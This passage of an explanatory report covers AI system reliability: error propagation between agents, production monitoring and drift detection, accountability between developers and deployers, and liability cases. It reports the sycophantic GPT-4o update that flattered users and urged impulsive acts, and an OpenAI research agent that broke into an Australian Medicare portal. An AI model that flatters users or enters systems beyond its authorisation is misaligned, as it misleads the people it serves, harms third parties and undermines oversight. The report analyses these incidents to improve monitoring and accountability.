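|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Software repair | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Average | 45.5% | 38.0% | 44.0% |

Single agents failed 54.5% of tasks on average, so a group that failed every task would have a failure rate only 1.8 times as high. Kim and colleagues put the actual ratios at about 1.1 to 1.3. The ratios calculated from the averages in the table are 1.14 for independent agents and 1.03 for those with a coordinator.

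These averages combine opposite effects. In financial analysis, a coordinator reduced the failure rate from 65% to 37%, a ratio of 0.57. The agents could study news, company filings and operations separately, and the coordinator combined their findings. In Minecraft, a coordinator raised the failure rate from 43% to 72%, a ratio of 1.66. A single agent could make a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. The group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and used much of its budget on messages.

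Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression to predict the success rate of each configuration. It explained only about 37% of the variation in data it had not been fitted to (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A simpler version that used only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents did almost as well (R² = 0.360). The main effect of trace-level amplification was indistinguishable from zero (*p* = 0.66). This is unsurprising because they used one amplification figure per arrangement for all six benchmarks, and the same arrangement can help with one task and hurt another. The regression was better at identifying the best arrangement for a task, which it did in 87% of held-out configurations.

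A coordinator probably catches some errors that independent agents would let through. But it won't cut wrong results by three quarters, even though 4.4 is about a quarter of 17.2.

### Predicting the whole from its parts

If each agent's score is such a poor guide to how the group performs, developers might do better to measure how each agent responds to errors. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, ran the same question through a group of agents twice, once normally and once with a planted error. They measured how much each agent's input and output changed, and estimated from many such pairs how strongly each agent passes on different kinds of error. They then combined these estimates along the connections between the agents. In a simplified example with one kind of error, if one agent passes on half of the error and the next passes on 80% of what it receives,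 40% of the original error reaches the end. If several paths lead to the final answer, their contributions add up.

The researchers tested the method on three Qwen models and six arrangements of agents. The method ranked situations by how strongly the final output would change, and its rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured rankings. A method that predicted the final change from the planted error, without using the steps in between, reached 0.47. A developer who knows how the parts connect can therefore learn a lot about the whole system from how each part responds.

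The method is better at ranking than at predicting the size of a change. Across ten sets of questions, the correlation averaged 0.81, but the average error in predicted size ranged from 0.02 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method also predicts only how much the output changes after a planted error, so it doesn't estimate how often the system will be wrong in ordinary use. Another language model scored the changes, so that model's mistakes also affect the results.

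Yu and colleagues also found that a factual error in information given to all the agents lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. The same kind of error in one agent's input lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points. Several agents can compensate for one that is misinformed, but they offer much less protection against an error in a record they all read. At the benefits agency, adding more agents would do little about an error in the income database.

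A component's test score describes how well it does on the inputs in the test. A developer who knows that an agent extracts income figures correctly from 95% of clean documents still does not know how it handles a document that an earlier agent has summarised wrongly. A thorough model review could test this on the agent alone by planting errors in its input. But whether the agent and its checker make the same errors depends on which checker the organisation uses, and whether the agent's errors matter depends on what the next program does with the figures. A high score is still useful, because a chain cannot be more reliable than its weakest step if every step is essential and nothing corrects its errors.

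Stronger models reduce the problem considerably. They make fewer errors, and the gains multiply over a long chain. In the 2025 tests by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 could add up more than 2,100 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stronger models may also make some chains unnecessary. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower the success rate once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks.

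But a stronger model is not necessarily better at resisting the errors it receives. The largest model Yu and colleagues tested was the most accurate in every arrangement before they planted errors, yet its accuracy fell by 21 to 33 points when all the agents received the same false information. When Gong and colleagues used stronger models to write the messages, fewer correct answers were lost because fewer messages were wrong. Wrong messages could still override correct answers, though. If stronger models increasingly make the same mistakes as each other, the remaining errors will be harder for another model to catch.

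A better model also doesn't help a consumer that has adapted to the old one. The housing department missed 40 more fraudulent applications because the fraud team had corrected its scores, and a more accurate model that scored on a different scale could have caused the same problem.

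## What can monitoring in production detect?

Production monitoring is the measurement of a system in real use, and what it detects depends on where the organisation measures. When the fraud team halved its scores, the housing department's checks fell from 300 to 100. Anyone counting the checks could have noticed the drop quickly, but a monitor on the fraud model's calibration would have shown only an improvement.

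The table lists six signals, from the furthest from harm to the closest, with the benefits agency as the example.

| Signal | What it can detect | How soon | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service health | Crashes, slow responses, missing data feeds | Minutes | Wrong answers that arrive on time |
| Inputs | New kinds of claimant, broken or redefined fields | Days | A new link between the same inputs and fraud |
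| Outputs | A jump or fall in the number of flags | Days | Whether the flags are right |
| Agreement with later outcomes | Falling accuracy | Weeks to years | Cases whose true answer nobody learns |
| Overrides and complaints | Problems nobody thought to measure | Hours to months | People who do not notice or do not complain |
| Outcomes for the people affected | Lost income, missed rent | Months to years | The cause, unless there is a comparison group |

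### Service health, inputs and outputs

A system can perform normally on every engineering measure and still give bad answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a case from August 2025, when a routing error sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. The servers still replied, but with worse answers. The error affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic. The company's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

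Monitoring of inputs looks for drift, a change over time that makes earlier test results unreliable. Write X for a case's inputs and Y for its true outcome. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, distinguish three types:

- Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of X, as when a recession brings in many first-time claimants.
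- Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, as when fraud rises from 1% of claims to 2%.
- Concept drift is a change in the chance of Y for a given X, as when fraudsters learn to copy the claims of honest households.

A common measure of input drift is the population stability index (PSI). It sorts an input's values into bins and compares each bin's share of recent cases, *a*, with its share of the reference data, *e*:

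PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) ln(*a*/*e*)

The population stability index (PSI) is zero when two distributions are identical, and a common rule is to raise an alarm when it exceeds 0.2. If the share of claimants under 40 rises from 50% to 70%, the PSI calculated on two age groups, under 40 and 40 or over, is about 0.17, just below the alarm threshold.

An alarm does not mean that accuracy has fallen, because the model may handle the new claimants just as well. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. The method samples alternative versions of the model that also fit its training data, and measures how often they disagree with the deployed version on new cases. Unusually frequent disagreement suggests that the training data do not settle how to handle those cases. The method's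 guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data have changed.

Flags are easier to count. If the agency's 100,000 claims arrive evenly over 50 weeks, it flags about 115 of 2,000 claims each week, and chance alone will nearly always keep the figure between 84 and 146. If fraud doubled to 2% of claims, the weekly figure would rise only to about 130, so a typical week would not look unusual. Over 13 weeks, however, the total would be about 1,690 instead of 1,495, a difference that chance alone would almost never produce. The agency would know that something had changed, but not whether there was more fraud or the model was flagging more honest people.

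Monitoring a model's inputs and outputs cannot detect a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome if the distribution of the inputs stays the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that the model's scores, and any statistic a monitor calculates from the inputs, are functions of those inputs, so their distributions stay the same too. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested this by planting drift in a dataset of about 590,000 transactions. A combination of label-free signals detected the drift in every test where the inputs changed, but never when only their relation to fraud changed. Fraudsters have an incentive to cause this second kind of change, since a claim that looks ordinary is harder to catch.

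### Late and missing answers

To detect concept drift, the agency has to compare predictions with true outcomes. *Monitoring and explainability of models in production* (2020) notes that these outcomes arrive almost at once in internet advertising, but slowly and at some cost in many other uses. A bank may wait days or weeks for customers to report a fraudulent card payment, and a hospital may wait years to learn how a patient fares. Solozobov calls this wait the blind period.

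*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how much delays in learning outcomes can hinder monitoring. It simulated a declining mental-health model with an alarm for a fall of more than 5% in precision, the share of flags that are right. The alarm went off soon after the decline began when outcomes were known immediately, but never went off during the simulation when they took months or years, as mental-health outcomes do in practice.

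Some tools estimate accuracy from the model's own probabilities, which works only while the model is calibrated. But concept drift disrupts calibration, and Solozobov points out that the estimates therefore tend to be too optimistic when the organisation most needs them.

Monitoring cannot check predictions whose outcomes are never observed. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Suppose a lender rejects everyone with a predicted default risk above 10%, and its model gives self-employed applicants a risk of 30% when the true figure is 5%. The lender makes no loans to self-employed people, so it can never discover the mistake from its repayment records, and the model could look accurate on every loan it has made.

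*How Costly is Noise?* (2021) suggests checking whether rejected mortgage applicants later defaulted on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, as a partial remedy. Lenders also use "reject inference", which uses the behaviour of accepted applicants to estimate how rejected ones would have behaved. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), Crook and Banasik found that the assumption this method needs holds only under narrow conditions. A lender could also approve a random few of the applicants it would otherwise reject, and accept some losses to learn whether they repay.

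The benefits agency has the same problem with the 200 frauds among its 94,250 cleared claims, but it can investigate a cleared claim without paying out anything extra. Random checks take a lot of time because missed fraud is rare. To have an 80% chance of noticing that missed fraud had doubled, caseworkers would need to check about 4,300 cleared claims a year, which would take 2,150 hours at half an hour each.

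Checking the claims that the model nearly flagged may take less time. If half the missed frauds are among the 5,000 highest-scoring cleared claims, 500 checks there would take 250 hours and have a similar chance of detecting a doubling of missed frauds within that group. These checks would not detect a new type of fraud that receives low scores, so the agency should also check a small random sample of the other cleared claims.

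Staff can also change the outcome by acting on the prediction. If a sepsis alert leads to treatment that prevents septic shock, the record may count the alert as false. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) warns that ordinary accuracy figures are biased unless the analyst adjusts for who received treatment. Even with that adjustment, accuracy can rise while harm grows, as happened at the radiotherapy hospital.

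Results by group also matter in production. If immigrants file a tenth of honest claims and the share of these that the model wrongly flags rises from 5% to 15%, while staying at 5% for everyone else, the overall share rises only to 6%. Dolin and colleagues therefore recommend a separate test for whether errors have become concentrated in particular groups.

### Overrides, complaints and outcomes for people

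Override data are available as soon as staff act, but they are ambiguous. If caseworkers reject fewer flags than before, the model may have improved, or the caseworkers may have stopped checking. The agency could find out which by asking a second caseworker to review some of the claims with accepted flags without seeing the first decision.

User complaints can expose problems that no metric covers. In 2026, users of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, reported that it had become less capable. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how Anthropic eventually traced these reports to three changes in the software around the model.

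| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce delays | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| An instruction to write shorter replies | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Customers who reached the same models through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected, so a review of the models alone would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic had tested the changes, but code reviews, automated tests and use by staff did not catch the bug. The instruction passed several weeks of testing, and a 3% drop in performance appeared only in a broader set of evaluations run during the investigation.

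Anthropic says users' reports allowed it to find and fix the problems. But it had trouble telling the early reports from the usual variation in feedback, and Fortune (2026) describes users who felt that the company had dismissed their complaints. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method that does not rely on formal complaints. A reasoning model examines users' responses in conversation for signs that the AI has done something wrong.

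Programmers notice when their tools get worse, but a household whose payment is late may not know that a model flagged its claim, so the agency has to ask such households what happened to them. It could survey honest households with scores just above and just below the flagging threshold, who should be similar except for the flag. With 200 households in each group, the survey would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in the share that missed rent. The results would arrive months after the harm, but none of the other signals measures missed rent.

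### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

User feedback can also mislead a developer. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

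Before release, the update did well on most of OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, users seemed to like it. Expert testers who tried it by hand did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but some felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but its release process had no test for it. The company put the positive results ahead of the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

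OpenAI's A/B test of the update was a weak safeguard against flattery because it relied on users' ratings, preferences and usage. OpenAI had also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update's training. If people tend to like flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them more and also do well in a test that uses their ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

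OpenAI monitored usage, feedback and internal signals for two days after the release. By Sunday, 27 April, it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The response was fast, but the rollout to ChatGPT's users was already complete. OpenAI's account includes no estimate of how many people received harmful advice.

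The company then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if A/B tests looked good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It planned to offer some updates to volunteers first, and to announce even subtle changes.

Sycophancy is a property of the model, so a better model review could have caught it. OpenAI could measure sycophancy before release once it knew what to look for. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the GPT-5 system card, quotes a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main version of GPT-5, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

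OpenAI has since made its tests more realistic by replaying past conversations with a new model to see how it would respond, a method described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 when GPT-5.4 came into use, the method had predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a method based on deliberately challenging prompts. But a replay cannot show how real users would have reacted to the new replies, so it would not replace monitoring after release.

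### The difficulties practitioners report

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects problems like these from people who work on monitoring. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The researchers held three workshops in 2025 with more than 200 participants, reviewed 87 papers, and sorted the material into six categories of monitoring.

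| Category | What it measures | Main gaps and barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Detecting drift, finding reliable true answers, setting baselines and thresholds |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Little research on feedback between people and AI, or on users' intentions and behaviour |
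| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | Detecting models that behave deceptively |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service, complex policies |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties of the system with wide effects | No settled measures of benefit, harms spread thinly over many people |

Participants described some problems that affect every category: a lack of trusted standards, poor sharing of information about incidents, competitive pressure to release products quickly, and a shortage of money and qualified staff.

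Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and had the widest range of problems of any category. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may be neglecting human factors. Their suggestion is tentative, because the number of comments depended on who attended and the papers were not a random sample, but it is consistent with the shortage of studies that observe people using medical chatbots.

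The report covers the AI system and the components that interact with it directly. It leaves out measurements of society and the wider economy to keep the subject manageable. At the benefits agency, that scope would include how caseworkers respond to a flag, but probably not evictions that follow from stopped payments. An organisation that followed the six categories closely could still fail to measure the harm that matters most to the people affected.

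### A monitoring plan

One workshop participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Many organisations may have no plan at all. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. A usable plan states what the organisation will measure, which result triggers a response, which cases it will sample, who is responsible, and what that person must do. The benefits agency's plan might look like this, if a flag leads to a second look:

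| Quantity | Threshold | Sampling | Owner | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with no income figure | More than 1% in a day | All claims | Data engineer | Send these claims to caseworkers without a score and repair the feed |
| Flags per week | Below 84 or above 146 | All claims | Model's owner | Check the inputs and recent software changes within two days |
| Share of flags that are right | Below 9% over four weeks | All flags | Head of casework | Find the cause within two weeks or suspend the flags |
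| Fraud among cleared claims | 16 or more cases in a year | 500 of the 5,000 highest-scoring cleared claims | Head of fraud | Investigate the missed cases and decide whether to retrain |
| Wait after a flag | More than ten working days | All flagged claims | Head of benefits | Pay the household while the review continues |
| Missed rent after a wrong flag | 10 points higher than in the comparison group | 200 honest households on each side of the flagging threshold, twice a year | Outside evaluator | Report to the agency's director, who must change the procedure |

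The agency can calculate some of these thresholds from chance variation. It makes about 460 flags in four weeks, of which about 64 (14%) are right, and chance alone would very rarely reduce that share to 9%. Other thresholds, such as how long a household can manage without its payment, are judgements about harm that no statistical test can settle.

With enough data, even a trivial decline in performance becomes statistically significant. Dolin and colleagues propose that the organisation first choose the largest acceptable decline, τ, and then test whether M₀ − M₁ is greater than τ rather than zero, where M₀ is performance before deployment and M₁ is performance now.

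The owner must have the power to take the required action. The data engineer can repair a feed but probably cannot order the agency to pay a household. The plan also needs updating when the model's use changes. If the agency began to stop payments automatically, no one would review the flags anymore, so the third row would have no new data.

### Privacy, cost and alarm fatigue

Monitoring can require access to sensitive records. During the 2025 incident, Anthropic's privacy rules limited its engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which protected users but made the bugs harder to reproduce. Many useful signals, such as the number of flags, require only totals. When an organisation needs the full records, it can limit what it uses. For its replay study, OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations from people who allowed it to use their data to improve its models, removed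 identifying information automatically and published only aggregate results. However, people who opt out may use the product differently, and removing personal details can make it harder to see whether errors affect one group more than others.

Monitoring also takes staff time. The agency's 500 targeted checks would take 250 hours a year, compared with the roughly 2,900 hours that caseworkers already spend on flags. Measuring the share of flags that are right would take almost no extra time, because caseworkers record their decisions anyway. The budget for monitoring should depend on how much damage an undetected error could do. The household survey costs more, and would be hard to justify for a model that only sorts the internal post.

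Frequent false alarms are harder to deal with, because staff learn to ignore alarms. If the agency tests 20 inputs every day and each test has a 5% false alarm rate, it will get an average of one false alarm a day. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with no drift. With batches of 50 cases a day, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 cases a day, it raised an alarm on an average of 1.6 days, and with 300 it raised none. This is largely because small batches vary more by chance. With ten bins and 50 cases, that variation alone gives an input an average PSI of about 0.18, close to the usual threshold of 0.2.

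Larger batches reduce false alarms but delay detection. Stricter thresholds also reduce false alarms but can miss real changes. One of the detectors Singh tested almost never raised a false alarm, but at its default settings it missed nearly all the drift Singh had deliberately introduced. The agency could instead reserve alarms for quantities that have an owner and a required action, and put the rest in a weekly report. A small shift in claimants' ages would go in the report, while a household waiting more than ten working days for its payment would trigger an alarm.

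## Who can see the harm when developer and deployer are different organisations?

The benefits agency's monitoring plan assumes that somebody can look at both the model and the claims. If the agency buys the model from a supplier and runs it on its own computers, probably nobody can look at both. The table shows what each party would usually know after the model wrongly flags an honest household and the agency stops the payment.

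| | Developer | Agency | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| What data the model learned from | Yes | What the developer discloses | No |
| Which kinds of claim the model handles badly | What its tests revealed | What caseworkers notice | No |
| That a model flagged this claim | No | Yes | Often not |
| That the flag was wrong | No | Only if a caseworker checks | Knows its claim was honest |
| What the lost income led to | No | Only if it asks | Yes |

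The household has the best evidence of the harm but knows less than the agency or the developer about its cause. If it complains that a payment is late, the agency may record a delay and never connect it with the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers also sees the inputs and the scores, but it does not see what the agency did with them.

*Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, argues that both developers and deployers should be accountable. Developers make the early decisions and know things that others cannot easily find out. Deployers control the setting, may use the model in ways nobody intended, and sometimes train it further, which makes them developers too. In its comment to the administration, the Center for Data Innovation argued that regulators should focus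 on the organisations that operate AI, because they make the most important decisions about its effects. That argument is good when the harm comes from the deploying agency's choice to stop payments without further review, but weaker when it comes from a flaw in training data that the agency has never seen.

### What would have to pass each way

NTIA wants developers to tell deployers about intended uses, and deployers to tell developers about refinements and actual impacts. For the fraud model, the developer would need to disclose which claims it tested, how it defined fraud, how results differed between groups and where the model is known to fail. It would also need to announce changes in advance. A supplier knows who its customers are, whereas the fraud team did not know that the housing department used its scores.

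Outsiders sometimes discover a change only from the outputs. Around 2 February 2026, while States United's *AI and Elections* was testing how AI platforms answer voters' questions, Google's AI began to return lists of links instead of written summaries. The change was uneven and seemed to affect election questions more than others. When the researchers asked the AI for the reason, its answer included both accuracy and making search more profitable, but a model's answer is poor evidence of its maker's motives.

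The developer, in turn, needs reports from many deployers, because one deployer may have too few cases to recognise a fault. Suppose 20 agencies use the fraud model, and each receives 50 honest claims a year from people who have recently changed their surname. The model normally flags 5% of these claims, but a fault raises this to 10%. Each agency would then see about five wrong flags a year instead of two or three. Even without a fault, an agency would see five or more about one year in ten, so no single agency could be confident that something was wrong. Across all 20, the total would rise from about 50 to about 100, which would almost never happen by chance. The developer would also need the number of claims, since 100 wrong flags would be double the normal rate among 1,000 claims but only a fifth of it among 10,000.

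Neither side has much incentive to share this information. An agency that reports wrong flags admits that it stopped honest people's payments, and a developer that warns of a fault gives its customers a reason to leave.

### Chatbots and voting deadlines

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), using voters' questions. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's report on the results. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter into, say, missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

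Anthropic replied that IFPG did part of its research through an API, the interface for software developers, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG said it had compared Claude's answers through the API with those on the web and found them similar. That comparison was internal, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes two of the safeguards as features of Claude.ai, the company's consumer app. One is a set of standing instructions on political neutrality, and the other is a banner that directs people to TurboVote, a nonpartisan source of voting information. If an answer gives the wrong deadline, a voter who follows the banner may find the right one, but the banner does not correct the answer.

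Given Anthropic's reply, a company that builds a voter information service on Claude cannot assume that it gets the banner or the standing instructions, and should test what its own users will see. Anthropic's own products can also have problems that the API does not, as when Claude Code got worse and API customers were unaffected.

In April, Anthropic reported that two of its models responded appropriately to 100% and 99.8% of 600 test prompts, refusing harmful election requests and helping with legitimate ones. It also reported that the models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms. Neither test measured whether the answers were correct, so a model could do well on both and still give a voter the wrong deadline.

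Anthropic also knows what people ask in its own app. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week in September. About 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the share about elections or voting had passed 5% by Election Day, and that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding when the contest was a judicial race or a ballot measure. The September averages were therefore a poor guide to the days and contests in which an error would matter most.

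These figures cover only Claude.ai, not services that other companies build on the API. The testers knew which answers were wrong but not how many real voters received similar ones. Neither set of figures shows how many people missed a deadline.

### A breach of an Australian government portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had both developed and deployed the agent, so in this case information about the break-in had to reach an organisation that had no part in the agent's use. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament.

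| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent, asked to research medical spending, breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
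| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 96 |

OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which may explain much of the first 54 days of the delay. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI already had a record of the breach. It then wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public.

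OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the unauthorised access and the response to it. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the model was for internal use and lacked the safeguards of its public products. A review of those products would therefore not have covered the system that did the damage. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) adds that the activity also involved websites and systems linked to three other public bodies.

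ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives the government's account. Albanese said that OpenAI took "way too long" to inform the government and did so in an unacceptable way. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the data as not particularly sensitive. Albanese dated the breach to 18 July, a month later than the date in the tabled documents. The government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed its officials on 22 September. An inquiry is to examine why Australia's own security agencies had not noticed the breach. Xinhua reported that Albanese later described OpenAI as constructive and open.

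OpenAI sent the email after 83 of the 96 days had passed. A deadline that started when OpenAI recorded the incident could have saved weeks, while a better contact address would have saved little time.

### The strike on Minab

A developer may not even learn whether its model was involved in a harm. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes the role of Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir that helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the cause remains unsettled.

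Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported.

Claude may have played no part in choosing the target. To find out, an investigator would need the military's records of what Maven showed its users, how old the intelligence was and who approved the strike, along with any text that Claude produced. Even if a human approved every target, the investigator would still need to establish from those records whether that person had the time and information to reject one. Anthropic could not answer these questions by examining the model.

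### Contracts, incident reports and audits

When the parties have a contract, it can require some of the missing information to pass between them. The benefits agency could ask for these terms:

- The developer gives 30 days' notice of any change and keeps the old version available in the meantime.
- Each side reports serious incidents to a named person at the other within five working days.
- The developer supplies its test results by group, and the agency supplies the number of flags, the number it found to be wrong and what happened to the households.
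- Both sides keep their logs and let an independent auditor examine them.
- The agency may share faults with the developer's other customers.

An agency that is a model's largest customer might get all of this. A small firm that uses a general-purpose language model will probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms. A clause that makes the developer pay for certain losses would compensate the agency, but would not help it notice them. No contract between a developer and its customers covers third parties, such as the government body whose portal OpenAI's agent entered.

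Incident reports can spread information more widely. NTIA lists them, along with audits and public disclosures, as ways to pass information along the chain. A useful report would give the model's version, how people were using it, the number of cases, the harm and the remedy. The organisation at risk should receive the details first, because publishing an unrepaired vulnerability would help attackers. According to ABC News, OpenAI introduced its own framework in September for tracking and disclosing unauthorised actions by its models. Under a voluntary scheme like this, the company that caused the incident decides how to classify it and when to tell anyone, which was the weak point in the Medicare case.

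An auditor can sometimes see data that the developer and the agency won't show each other. The developer may want to protect its training data, and the agency must protect its claimants' records, but both could give access to an auditor bound to secrecy. The auditor could then check whether the claims the agency wrongly flagged resemble cases that were rare in the training data. But an audit only describes the system as it was that day, and the developer may update the model a week later.

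### Testing without access to the model

A deployer that cannot inspect a model can still test its own application. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (Pinacho-Davidson, 2026) proposes a way to do this for applications built on language models. The proposal uses the "zero trust" principle from computer security, which means not assuming that any component is trustworthy and verifying what you can. Banks are familiar with this duty because guidance on model risk has long covered the models they buy.

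The proposal has two stages. In a black-box evaluation, the deployer uses automated tools to send the model many questions and records the harmful answers. It rates an answer as more severe if ordinary conversation can produce it than if a user has to manipulate the model. In a grey-box evaluation, the deployer adds what it knows about its users, its rules and how the software works, and estimates the risk in that setting.

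Suppose the benefits agency's chatbot sometimes tells claimants the wrong deadline for renewing a claim. The fault is severe in Pinacho-Davidson's sense, because an ordinary question triggers it. The risk is small if the agency also posts every claimant a reminder with the right date, and large if a late renewal ends the payments. Only the agency can tell which case applies, and it can do this without seeing the model's training data.

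An agency could find no serious errors in 300 random test questions and still deploy a chatbot that gives many seriously wrong answers. If the chatbot gets 1% of questions seriously wrong, the chance that the test reveals none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The agency could therefore be fairly confident only that the rate was below about 1%, which would allow up to about 1,000 seriously wrong answers in 100,000 questions a year. It would also have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model, and it might not know when that happened. Running a fixed set of questions every week would at least reveal large changes.

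### Liability so far

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for the chatbot's information, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. The award was just over C$800, but the reasoning would apply to larger losses. A deployer that had never tested its chatbot would find it hard to show that it had taken reasonable care.

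Suppliers can also be sued over how their customers use their software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who says he applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs is suing Workday, whose software the employers used to screen applicants, for alleged discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday argued that employers make the hiring decisions. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because its software allegedly took part in deciding whom to reject and did not merely apply the employers' own criteria.

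*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned the death of a 14-year-old who had used a companion chatbot. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a claim against Google proceed on the theory that it had supplied a component of the product. The parties later agreed to settle, so no court decided whether Google was liable.

These cases suggest that a deployer cannot avoid liability by blaming its chatbot, and that a developer whose model makes part of the decision cannot count on avoiding it by blaming its customer. But the evidence is thin, because the Canadian decision came from a small-claims tribunal and the two American rulings decided only that a claim could go ahead, assuming the allegations were true. None of them settles how a developer and a deployer should divide the cost, which will often depend on their contract. When there is no customer, the criminal law may apply. According to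 ABC News, the Australian inquiry will consider whether OpenAI could face charges.

Liability gives organisations a reason to test, but it can also discourage them from keeping records. An agency's log of wrong flags would help the developer find a fault, but it would also help a claimant's lawyer. People can also sue only if they suspect a model was involved, and a household whose payment is late may never suspect this.

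### Why small deployers may be unable to do the work

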